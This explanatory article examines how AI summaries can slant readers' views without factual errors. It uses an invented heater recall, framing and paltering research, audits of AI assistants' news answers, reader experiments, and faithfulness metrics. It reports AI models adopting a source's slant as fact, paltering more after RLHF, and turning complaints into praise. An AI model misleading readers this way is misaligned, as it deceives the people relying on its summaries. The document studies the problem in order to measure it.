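# Measuring slant in AI summaries that contain no factual errors

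## What an accurate but slanted summary is

An AI summary is a short text in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, condenses one or more longer documents. People now read such summaries of news stories, company announcements, medical papers and search results, often without opening the originals. Developers and researchers who check the summaries look mostly for errors, such as invented names, wrong numbers and claims the original doesn't support. A summary with no such errors can still be slanted, meaning that it presents the facts in a way that favors or disfavors a party, product or position. Researchers studied slant in journalism for decades before language models existed, but they have only recently begun to measure it in AI summaries. Their results depend heavily on what they compare the summary with.

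### An invented example

Suppose (the case is invented) that a company tests 200 heaters of a type already in the shops. Fourteen fail. No customer has reported an injury, but the company stops sales. A public test report lists the 14 failures. The company's press release runs:

> In recent testing, 93% of our heaters passed. We have begun a precautionary pause in sales.

Two language models then summarize the news.

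> Summary A: In recent testing, 93% of the company's heaters passed. The company has begun a precautionary pause in sales.

> Summary B: The company stopped selling the heater after 14 of 200 units failed in testing.

No statement in either summary is false. The 93% figure is correct (186 out of 200), sales did stop, and the company can defend the word "precautionary" because there have been no injuries so far. But someone who reads only Summary A will probably picture a careful firm with a sound product, and someone who reads only Summary B will picture a firm with a faulty product.

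Slant enters Summary A in four ways. The easiest to see is the choice of words. "Pause" implies that sales will resume, and "precautionary" implies that the danger is still hypothetical. The choice of facts matters at least as much. Summary A includes the pass rate but omits the number of failures, the sample size and any link between the test and the halt. The order of the facts also adds slant. Because the pass rate comes first, the halt looks like an extra step by a cautious manufacturer. If the halt came first, readers would already be wondering why sales stopped when they reached "93%", and would begin to think about the other 7%. Finally, Summary A drops the attribution. The "we" in the release shows who is calling the halt precautionary, but Summary A states that description as fact.

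Summary B has a slant of its own, incidentally. It omits the absence of injuries, and the company's lawyers would surely object to it.

Real reporting can be slanted in the same way. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares the openings of three reports on a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003. Fox News wrote that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis" and captured eight. The New York Times wrote that "as many as 54 insurgents" had been killed, and that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that commanders admitted having no proof, and that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. The figure of 54 appears in all three. The paper attributes the differences to omission, wording and how much credit each outlet gave the military as a source.

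Communication scholars call the general practice framing. Most of them start from Entman's (1993) definition in *Framing*, that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", so that the text promotes a certain definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy. A frame need not include all four. The heater release includes perhaps two, since it defines the situation as a precaution and presents the company as responsible. Entman defines salience as how noticeable, meaningful or memorable information is to an audience, and a writer can raise it through placement, repetition or word choice. Omission counts too, because readers who never see the alternative description have little basis for questioning the one they are given.

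Entman also warned that journalists who follow the rules of objective reporting often let the most skillful media manipulators impose their frames on the news. His remedy was to make two interpretations equally accessible to an inattentive reader, which takes more than adding a few facts from the other side. Putting a failure count in the last line of a summary headed "precautionary pause" would not achieve that. He distinguished the frame in a text from its influence on an audience, which depends on what readers already believe. The next section covers experiments on how large that influence is.

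### True, supported and still misleading

The usual checks on summaries measure either faithfulness or factuality. Faithfulness is how well the source text supports the summary's statements. Factuality is how far those statements are true of the world, whatever the source contains. A summary that is faithful is usually also factual, and vice versa.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, while allowing paraphrase and whatever a reader can infer from the document. One BBC article in its data, about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London, never gave the year of the election. A model correctly added "2016", in a sentence that also got the candidate's name wrong. The year was factual but unfaithful to the article. *FaithBench* (2024), a test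 set for hallucinations in summaries, gives a starker example. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination in a summary of it, even though the statement is true. By the same logic, a faithful summary of that passage would repeat the false claim.

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary should contain only information from its source. They favored allowing outside knowledge if it is true and improves the summary.

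The heater case shows why the dispute matters for slant. If a model has only the press release, Summary A is faithful and Summary B is not, because "14" and "200" don't appear in the release and can't be worked out from "93%". On the strict definition, Summary B, which gives the failure count, therefore contains a hallucination. If the model also has the test report, both summaries are faithful. Both are also factual, so neither faithfulness nor factuality distinguishes them, and automatic metrics built on these definitions cannot detect the slant.

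Paltering means misleading people with true statements. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) compares it with a full lie, which has an intent to deceive, a literally false statement and a listener who ends up with a wrong belief. A palter has the intent and the wrong belief, but the statement is true. Schauer and Zeckhauser give an example from tournament bridge, which one of them plays. He might mention that he "got to the finals" of a world championship and leave out that a tenth of the pairs do. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) separates paltering from lying by omission, in which the deceiver stays silent, because a palterer actively says something true instead of disclosing the awkward fact. "93% of our heaters passed" fits that description well if the company meant to mislead.

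Palters are hard to prove and seldom punished, so Schauer and Zeckhauser expect people with something to gain to prefer them to lies. What this literature would call an interested source, one that gains if readers accept its description of events, is therefore likely to palter. A model that condenses a press release can repeat a palter with no aim of its own, and this would not be paltering, because Schauer and Zeckhauser reserve the term for deliberate deception.

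Research on AI applies the word "paltering" more loosely, to a model's output. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering as one category of model text produced with indifference to truth. It reports that paltering became more common and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the intent came from the experimenters, who had OpenAI's GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories. Even when restricted to true claims, the model found largely effective ways to mislead. The paper points out that fact-checkers have no individual claim to flag in such a text. Measuring slant doesn't require settling the question of intent, because the wrong impression is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

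### Who put the slant there

A slanted summary can come about in three ways, and they call for different tests and different repairs.

In the first, the model introduces a slant that its source lacks. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed AI assistants' answers to news questions for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) collects examples of the problems they found. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, ChatGPT answered that he often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Leaving out facts can also slant a summary, even without loaded words. ChatGPT wrote that, of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. Both 25 of 219 and 25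 of 29 use correct numbers, but they leave very different impressions. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) notes that such shifts in tone or emphasis can occur in ordinary headlines and summaries. There is less evidence on these shifts than on how well models label the bias of existing articles.

In the second case, the model keeps its source's slant but attributes it to the source. For the heater, the summary might read, "The company reported that 93% of its heaters had passed a recent test and described the halt in sales as a precautionary pause." The wording and the selection of facts are still the company's, but readers can see that the description is too.

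In the third, the model adopts the slant, which means it presents the source's characterization as fact, without attributing it to anyone. Summary A does this. So does an answer from Microsoft's Copilot which stated that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the main report of the same study, traces that sentence to an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Another Copilot answer presented the White House's account of how it set its tariffs as fact. This is a weaker example of accurate slant, because several economists had refuted the account, so an ordinary fact-check might have caught it. A fact-check can't settle whether a security guarantee is the best in modern history, or whether a halt in sales is "precautionary".

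Attribution and adoption are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. "The company announced a precautionary pause" attributes the announcement to the company but presents "precautionary" as a description of the pause, not as the company's claim. An attribution can also name a speaker but leave out their interest in the matter. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* records a Perplexity answer about why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits that quoted a "commentator" who was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Anyone who counts attributed and adopted statements has to decide how to classify sentences like these, and that decision will affect the totals.

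### Slanted compared with what?

Calling a text slanted means comparing it with some other text, real or imagined, that is less slanted. The economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) make this comparison explicit in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. They describe an outlet by its reporting strategy, a rule that turns the facts it has gathered into a report, and compare two such rules, σ and σ′. Suppose a reader believes that the outlet follows σ′. If the reader's beliefs tend to end up further to the right when the outlet actually follows σ than when it follows σ′, then σ is biased to the right of σ′. Formally, the distribution of the reader's resulting beliefs under σ must dominate the distribution under σ′, meaning that for every level of confidence in the right-hand conclusion, the reader is at least as likely to end up above it under σ as under σ′. The two rules must also draw on the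 same set of possible reports and rank them the same way. The same definition applies to slant toward a company if "to the right" is replaced with "in the company's favor".

The definition doesn't set a zero point, meaning a report with no slant. Gentzkow and colleagues allow one only in special cases, mainly when a report can use the same terms as the facts, as with a death toll. Slant can then be measured as the distance from the truthful report. When a report has to be less detailed than the facts, the writer must filter them, and no filter is naturally the neutral one. The best filter depends on the decision the reader faces. Someone running the heater in a bedroom needs the number of failures, while a retailer may care more about when sales resume. Every summary is less detailed than its source, so nearly all slant in summaries has no neutral report to measure it against.

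The definition also explains why losing an attribution does harm. A reader who knows that a text follows the press-release rule can discount it. Summary A leaves out the attribution, so the reader trusts it as if it followed a more even-handed rule.

Researchers have four candidates for the text to compare a summary with, and the most obvious is its source. Summary A has the same adjective, percentage, and order as the press release, so a measure of how favorable each text is to the company would return a difference of about zero. The same comparison would show a large shift against the company in Summary B, so a researcher who used the release as the baseline would report B as slanted and A as clean. The only difference between the release and Summary A is the speaker, which a comparison of wording does not measure. This baseline can therefore detect slant that the model introduced, but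 not slant that it adopted from the source.

The second candidate is the whole record, which here means the release plus the test report. Comparing Summary A with that record makes it obvious that the summary omits the 14 failures. But someone has to assemble the record and decide how much weight each item deserves, which introduces framing at an earlier step. This hardly matters with two documents, but it would matter a great deal for the battle in Samarra, where the parties disputed who the dead were.

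A third option is a human-written summary of the same material. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) use such summaries of BBC articles in *Frame In, Frame Out*. One cites a study's finding that some burgers and sausages sold in South Africa were made of donkey, water buffalo or goat. A model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The model's sentence is more evaluative and omits the study. But the pair alone cannot show whether the model introduced the slant by coining "growing scandal" or adopted it from the article.

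The human summaries are not neutral either, and a person on deadline might well have copied the heater release too. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that about 53% of the human summaries of political news carry a frame, as do 31% of those on health and science. These summaries come from a collection that Maynez and colleagues also examined. Their annotators checked 500 of the human-written summaries and found that 77% contained something the article did not support, largely because journalists had written them as opening sentences for the articles.

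The fourth baseline is the summary that the same model would have written had the source been worded differently. To get it, the researcher writes a second heater release that reports the same events in less flattering terms, gives it to the model, and compares the two summaries. If the summaries differ as the releases do, the model is passing on its source's slant, and the researcher can show this without defining a neutral summary. The two releases have to carry the same information. "186 of 200 passed" and "14 of 200 failed" are a fair pair, but "93% passed" and "14 of 200 failed" are not, because only the second gives the sample size. Even with a fair pair, the comparison would miss the slant of a model that made every summary a little kinder to the company, whichever release it received, because the two summaries would match.

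## How wording and selection change readers' judgments

The two heater releases that carry the same information, "186 of 200 passed" and "14 of 200 failed", are a matched pair, meaning two versions of a text that report the same events with different slant. Psychologists used matched pairs in experiments on people decades before anyone used them on language models. They randomly assign each participant one version and compare the groups' average answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the text.

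### The same facts in other words

The most famous pair of wordings comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

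| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Both groups chose between the same certain program and the same gamble, since if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Yet support for the certain program was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people avoid risks when they see outcomes as gains and take risks to avoid losses, and that which they see depends on the wording.

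The framing effect has held up, at about half its original size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original result corresponds to 1.13 and the replication to about 0.6. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) pooled 136 papers on a wider range of risky choices and found an average of 0.31.

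Reading that 93% of heaters passed is more like reading a food label than choosing between gambles. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) described ground beef to some people as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. People judged the beef labeled lean to be better, but the gap was smaller among those who also tasted it. Readers of a summary usually have no direct experience of what it describes.

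Researchers disagree about why seemingly equivalent wordings have different effects. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that the wordings differ in meaning, because many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he added the word "exactly", the effect disappeared. Kühberger (1995), in *The Framing of Decisions: A New Look at Old Problems*, had already removed it by describing each outcome in full, with both the saved and the dead. If that carries over to summaries, writing "186 passed and 14 failed" instead of "93% passed" is an easy way to avoid the effect.

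McKenzie and Nelson (2003) offer a different account in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*. People in their experiments were more likely to call a cup "half full" if it had started out empty, and listeners used the description to guess how the cup had started. The choice of wording therefore conveys information, and it is sensible for listeners to respond to it. Someone who hears "93% passed" from an engineer may reasonably conclude that 93% is good for a heater. That conclusion is unreliable if the manufacturer picked the figure, and readers of Summary A can't tell that it did because the summary repeats the press release without attribution.

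### Different facts, all of them true

Tversky and Kahneman's problem uses equivalence framing, in which the two versions are logically identical. In emphasis framing, the versions emphasize different considerations, each true or at least relevant. A standard example is *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997), in which students watched one of two local television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak and march.

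A slanted summary mostly resembles the television reports. It has to leave out most of its source, and what it keeps determines which considerations readers can weigh. Summary A contains a little equivalence framing, because "93% passed" and "7% failed" describe the same result. But most of the slant in both Summary A and Summary B is emphasis framing, which comes from what they leave out.

Research on emphasis is the best guide to the likely size of the effect on readers. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) pooled more than a hundred experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behavior. This gap is a reason for caution about experiments that ask people what they would buy or do, since telling a researcher that a heater sounds fine is much easier than spending money on one.

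In *The End of Framing as We Know It*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that emphasis experiments change what people are told as well as how they are told it, which makes "framing" hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. They would reserve the term for wordings that convey the same information. This is a good objection to a theory of framing, but it matters less for measuring slant, because an omission can mislead readers whether the effect is called framing or persuasion. However, someone who thinks less of the heater after learning about 14 failures has responded to evidence. The experiments can therefore show how much the opinions of Summary A's readers differ from those of Summary B's readers, but not which group is closer to the right opinion.

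### Competing frames and distrusted sources

Most framing experiments show people only one frame. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also showed people opposing frames, some stronger than others. One topic was a proposal to limit urban growth. A separate group, asked to rate the arguments in advance, rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the proposal, economic cost as a strong argument against it, and doubts about voters' competence to decide such issues as a weak argument against it.

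Two strong frames on opposite sides largely canceled each other out. A strong frame influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often. In some cases, a weak frame pushed opinion toward the strong frame it opposed. Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled results also show weaker framing effects when frames compete.

Entman wanted competing interpretations to be equally easy to notice, and these results suggest that they must also be comparably strong. If Summary A gave equal space to "some customers expressed disappointment", readers would still have little reason to judge the company harshly. People often read one summary instead of several articles. Five articles from five outlets may contain competing frames even if each is slanted, and a summary of all five can preserve that competition or remove it.

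Readers can also protect themselves by distrusting the source. Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, found that the same frames changed people's opinions only when they came from credible sources. In one experiment, statements about government help for the poor came from either Colin Powell, a widely respected former general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. In a second, an article about a Klan rally came from either The New York Times or the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid.

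A source can be knowledgeable and still have an interest in the outcome, as the heater company does. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) gave people estimates of a used car's value that came from a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or a neutral party. People adjusted for the friendships, but such adjustments can be too small. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, some of whom earned more when the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

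A summary that drops an attribution very likely removes this protection, but that is an inference, because Druckman changed who the source was and gave both groups a name to judge. A direct test would compare "The company has begun what it calls a precautionary pause" with "The company has begun a precautionary pause", with everything else unchanged. The effect might be small, since the second sentence still mentions the company and a suspicious reader may guess where the adjective came from.

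Even a clear attribution may protect readers only for a while. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave people articles from trusted and distrusted sources. The articles from distrusted sources changed fewer minds at first, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared. Readers seem to have remembered the message but stopped connecting it with its source.

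### Cancer specialists and spin

The students in these experiments were mostly judging matters outside their expertise. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether specialists reading about their own field would do better. In medical research, spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support.

The researchers began with 30 published abstracts. Each described a cancer trial with at least 100 patients and no statistically significant benefit on any of its primary outcomes, the main measures the trial was designed to test. Each abstract nevertheless made the treatment sound beneficial. The researchers rewrote all 30 without this spin, keeping each new version within 25 words of the original's length. They also removed authors' names, journals and titles, and replaced drug names with labels such as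 "treatment A", so that readers couldn't rely on their existing opinions of a drug.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same abstracts to language models, and their paper, *Caught in the Web of Words*, reprints one of the pairs. It describes a trial with 400 breast cancer patients, in which the primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed. Both versions give a hazard ratio of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The hazard ratio compares how fast patients progressed in the two groups, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Because the interval includes 1, the trial had not shown that either treatment was better. In the version with spin, treatment A "was as effective as" the comparator, and the conclusion offers it as another option for patients. The version without spin concludes only that treatment A "was not more effective than" the comparator.

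The rewritten abstract also changes which results are reported. It adds the death rates (35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with the comparator) and drops a comparison of overall clinical benefit that favored treatment A but was not statistically significant.

The trial randomly assigned 150 clinicians to an abstract with spin and 150 to one without. Each clinician read one abstract and answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The main question was whether treatment A would benefit patients. Clinicians who read spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They were also more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points. Yet they rated the study described in the abstract as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, so some may have sensed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the treatment. The two groups did not differ significantly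 in their ratings of the study's importance or of the case for another trial.

The 0.71-point difference is a small effect, with a d of roughly 0.25 when calculated from the confidence interval. The interval almost reaches zero, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. But the difference appeared even though the readers were experts and the abstract they read contained the figures that undercut its conclusion. Spin is also common. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Boutron's group that found it in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose primary result was not significant.

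The pairs are a slightly imperfect example of slant without factual error, because "as effective as" overstates what the trial showed. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two treatments are equal, so a strict checker could object to the phrase. "Not more effective than" is also slanted, since the trial hadn't shown treatment A to be less effective either. The 0.71-point difference therefore compares two wordings, neither of which is necessarily neutral.

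The evidence from later trials is mixed on how far this result extends. In *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with 567 clinicians in Japan, using an abstract about psychiatric treatment. The overstated conclusion raised ratings of the treatment's benefit by only 0.07 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Patients and carers seem more easily swayed, which matters for AI summaries because most people who ask a chatbot about a drug trial are in the patients' position. In *Three Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating the Impact of "Spin" in Health News Stories*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave patients and carers health news stories with or without spin. Spin raised the perceived chance of benefit by between 1.7 and 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, two to three times the difference among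 the cancer specialists.

### Readers of AI summaries

People wrote all the texts in those experiments. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study of AI text closest to the problem of accurate but slanted summaries. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions of summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. The summaries remained factually accurate.

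Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The Wikipedia group averaged 3.47. Readers of the liberal summaries averaged 3.67 (d = 0.28) and readers of the conservative ones 3.36 (d = −0.13). Readers of the default summaries, which were written without any request for a slant, averaged 3.57 (d = 0.14).

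The comparison with Wikipedia is the weaker part of the design. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, and its text differs from GPT-4o's in style as well as slant, so the default result shows only that GPT-4o's readers ended up somewhat to the left of Wikipedia's. The effect was also too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison between the liberal and conservative summaries is stronger, because the same model wrote both about the same events. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, a d of roughly 0.4.

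The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, about 0.2 points, but the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own leanings and produced less persuasive text.

The same team also measured what people learned, apparently using the same participants. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia, even when the summaries were politically slanted. Some of this advantage may have arisen because, in the first of their two experiments, the researchers gave the model the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. Still, the two papers together show that a slanted summary can leave people better informed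 about the facts and also shift their opinions, so a quiz on the content would have rated these summaries highly despite their slant.

People more often encounter AI summaries in search results. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

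Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favorable (d = 0.25), and those that stressed harms made them less favorable (d = −0.27). People's intentions and policy support changed less. Harm summaries shifted both by a little over 0.2, while the shifts from benefit summaries were too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the political research, in which attitudes change more easily than behavior. Placing a summary at the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes.

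The control group saw no summary, so comparisons with it combine the effect of slant with the effect of reading an extra paragraph about the topic. A third, balanced summary would have separated the two effects. The difference between the benefit and harm groups is easier to interpret because both read a summary, but the two summaries offered different considerations, as emphasis frames do.

Xu and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted AI in general, and on several measures the summaries had more effect on those who trusted it more. When a summary omits an attribution and repeats a company's description as fact, readers may judge that description by their trust in the AI system, because that is the only source they can see. Xu and colleagues did not vary attribution, so their result makes this idea plausible but does not test it. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*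 (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in conversations. People who talked with a politically biased model tended to move toward its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's, and those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

An experiment on shopping found much larger effects. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) mainly measure how often models change the sentiment of what they summarize. They added a test on readers after a reviewer objected that they had assumed, but not shown, an effect on human decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time,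 compared with 52.3% for the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were willing to pay only 4.5% more.

The paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. The researchers' chi-squared value of 78 implies around 700 choices, or about ten per person. The test treats these choices as independent, but choices by the same person are not, so it overstates the certainty of the result. A gap this wide would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test.

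A bigger problem with applying the figure to ordinary summaries is that the researchers deliberately picked cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. A summary that makes a complaint sound like praise misreports its source, so many of these texts would fail a careful check for faithfulness. Such changes are also rare. In the first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, they appeared in only about 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews, and models more often toned praise down. The study also compared summaries with full reviews, so the shorter, smoother text may have had some effect of its own. The 31-point figure is best read as the effect of a summary that gets the reviewer's opinion badly wrong, and subtler slant should have a smaller effect.

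In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) avoided the difference in style by taking Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for four products, including a camera and garbage bags, and reversing each judgment by hand. For example, they changed "fast" autofocus to slow, and changed the claim that a camera was worth the money to say that it wasn't. The 278 participants rated each product three times on five-point scales: after the seller's description, after either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and after whichever of these they hadn't yet seen.

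The two versions of a summary contradict each other, so at least one must misdescribe the camera, and the experiment can't measure the effect of accurate slant. On average, an AI summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction, but the effect depended on order. In the researchers' fitted model, the shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, people moved further toward the reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a fairly good opinion of the camera, leaving little room for improvement.

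People who went on to read the reviews could largely correct their first impression, which is mildly encouraging for the problem of slant. But this helps only those who keep reading, and a summary at the top of a page gives them a reason to stop. Participants in the experiment also ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so self-reports are a poor way to tell whether a summary influenced its readers.

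Most of the reader experiments test slant that pushes opinion for or against something, but a summary can also mislead by making a dispute look calmer or more even than it is. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on social media by Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries led people to see polarized discussions as balanced. A scale from "very negative" to "very positive" could miss that error.

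### What readers remember

In most of these experiments, participants give a judgment within minutes of reading. A few recent studies test memory instead, but they use false details, so they provide only indirect evidence about slant in accurate summaries. In *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 180 people read an article. Depending on their group, they then read an honest or misleading summary of it, talked with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did nothing more. Subtle misinformation in the chatbot conversations increased false memories. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, used a police incident to study how an AI-generated report affects memory and whether safeguards help. Their 432 participants first read an accurate summary and returned to the case 24 hours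 later. Sim, Eiger and Kohno's memory study of September 2026 also used false details.

If a later text can alter what people remember of an earlier one, a slanted summary might do the same without any false details. Readers would be most likely to misremember who said what. Researchers could test this by giving people a summary in which the company calls its pause precautionary, waiting a few weeks as Hovland and Weiss did, and then asking whether the pause was precautionary or the company had only said so.

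## Why faithfulness metrics pass slanted summaries

Developers can't run a reader experiment on every summary a system writes, so they rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score each summary. Most metrics that compare a summary with its source measure faithfulness. Given the heater company's press release and the test report as sources, such a metric should give a perfect score to both Summary A, with its 93% pass rate and "precautionary pause", and Summary B, with its 14 failures.

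### From shared words to entailment

The best-known early metric, ROUGE, dates from 2004 and doesn't use the source. It measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. According to *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020), ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Changing "passed" to "failed" in Summary A would make it badly wrong but would change its ROUGE scores little, because only one word would differ.

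*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) credits Maynez and colleagues with showing that ROUGE scores don't track faithfulness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) adds that ROUGE and its successor BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, agree less well with people's ratings when a large language model wrote the summary. Researchers still report ROUGE as a rough check on content, but they measure faithfulness in other ways.

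The first alternative was to test for entailment. A document entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the document is. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls a summary consistent if the source entails everything in it. To train their metric, FactCC, the researchers took sentences from news articles and made false versions by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing "not". They also made paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back, and labeled these correct. This trained FactCC to treat wrong names, numbers, pronouns and negations as errors, and changes of wording as harmless. It reached 74% accuracy on 503 hand-labeled examples, where guessing would give 50%.

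*SummaC* (2021) got better results from existing entailment models by comparing single sentences. Its simpler version scores how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. AlignScore (2023) uses one model trained on several language tasks to score how well a passage supports a sentence. FactCC is now mainly of historical interest, but *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) used both SummaC and AlignScore to grade 10,000 scientific abstracts.

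Another group of metrics, which includes QAFactEval, uses questions to check a summary against its source. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes two early examples, FEQA and QAGS. The program picks a phrase in the summary, generates a question that the phrase answers, and checks whether the source gives the same answer. For Summary A, the questions might be "What share of the heaters passed?" and "What has the company begun?" The press release gives the same answers as the summary, "93%" and "a precautionary pause in sales". Because every question comes from the summary, none of them is about the failures, which the summary leaves out.

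### Claim checkers and LLM judges

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, because sentences often mix true and false information. It then checks each fact against a trusted source. In a test on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, Wikipedia supported 58% of the atomic facts written by the version of ChatGPT available at the time. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that uses the same two steps.

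*MiniCheck* (2024) skips the splitting. A small model reads the document and one sentence of the summary, and labels the sentence supported or unsupported. To create its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim could be confirmed only by combining two sentences. GPT-4 then rewrote the documents without one of those sentences, so that they no longer supported the claim. The small model matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls a larger version the state of the art and uses the share of supported sentences as a summary's faithfulness score.

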